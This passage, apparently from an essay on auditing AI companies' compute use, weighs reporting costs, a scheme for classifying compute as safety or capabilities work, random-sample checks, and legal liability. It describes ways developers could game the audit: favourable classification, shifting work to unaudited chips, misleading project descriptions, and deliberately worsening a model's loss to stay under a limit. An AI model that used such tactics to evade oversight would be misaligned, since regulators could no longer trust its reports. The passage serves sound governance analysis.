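Too much secrecy can hide bad data. According to the Uptime Institute, the Netherlands was the first EU country to publish its data-centre figures and gave the most detail, and that detail exposed persistent quality problems. Outsiders can't find such problems when a country publishes only a national total.

The cost of reporting is a weaker objection, at least for data centres. The EIA estimates that its survey would take 12,200 hours a year and cost respondents $1.16 million, or about $830 each. A 1 MW data centre that runs at 60% of capacity and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour spends about $420,000 a year on electricity, so even at the smallest sites the survey would cost only about 0.2% as much as electricity. Auditing every job on an AI company's chips would cost much more. But large AI companies already need records of who is using which chips, so much of the extra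 cost would come from classifying the jobs and paying the auditor.

Favourable classification is harder to prevent. Dean and Larsen would count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer. A company could reasonably call the same job safety research. If half of the computing that Anthropic counted as safety work also improved capabilities, the 6% share would fall to 3% under Dean and Larsen's rule. They acknowledge that many cases are unclear and that a company could move work to chips outside the audit.

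Loss figures can be manipulated too. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily make a model's loss worse while barely reducing its useful abilities, and so stay within a limit. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agreed that it would be simple to deliberately worsen a model's loss on a known dataset.

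Dean and Larsen's main safeguard against misclassification is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. If 10% of the computing in that category were misclassified, the chance that the sample included at least one misclassified project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If 2% were misclassified, the chance would be 45%, though repeating the sample every two weeks would soon raise it. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from its description, and a company might describe it misleadingly.

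Legal liability would make false reporting riskier. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53. According to Ziosi, that law relies on government bodies to verify companies' claims. Companies could later include the reports in their financial disclosures, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

Sampling can't catch jobs that a company never logged, so an auditor would also need purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity bills to check the total. If a company had 1.1 million H100-equivalents but its logs and idle time accounted for only 1 million, 9% of its computing would be missing, more than the total error Dean and Larsen hope to allow.
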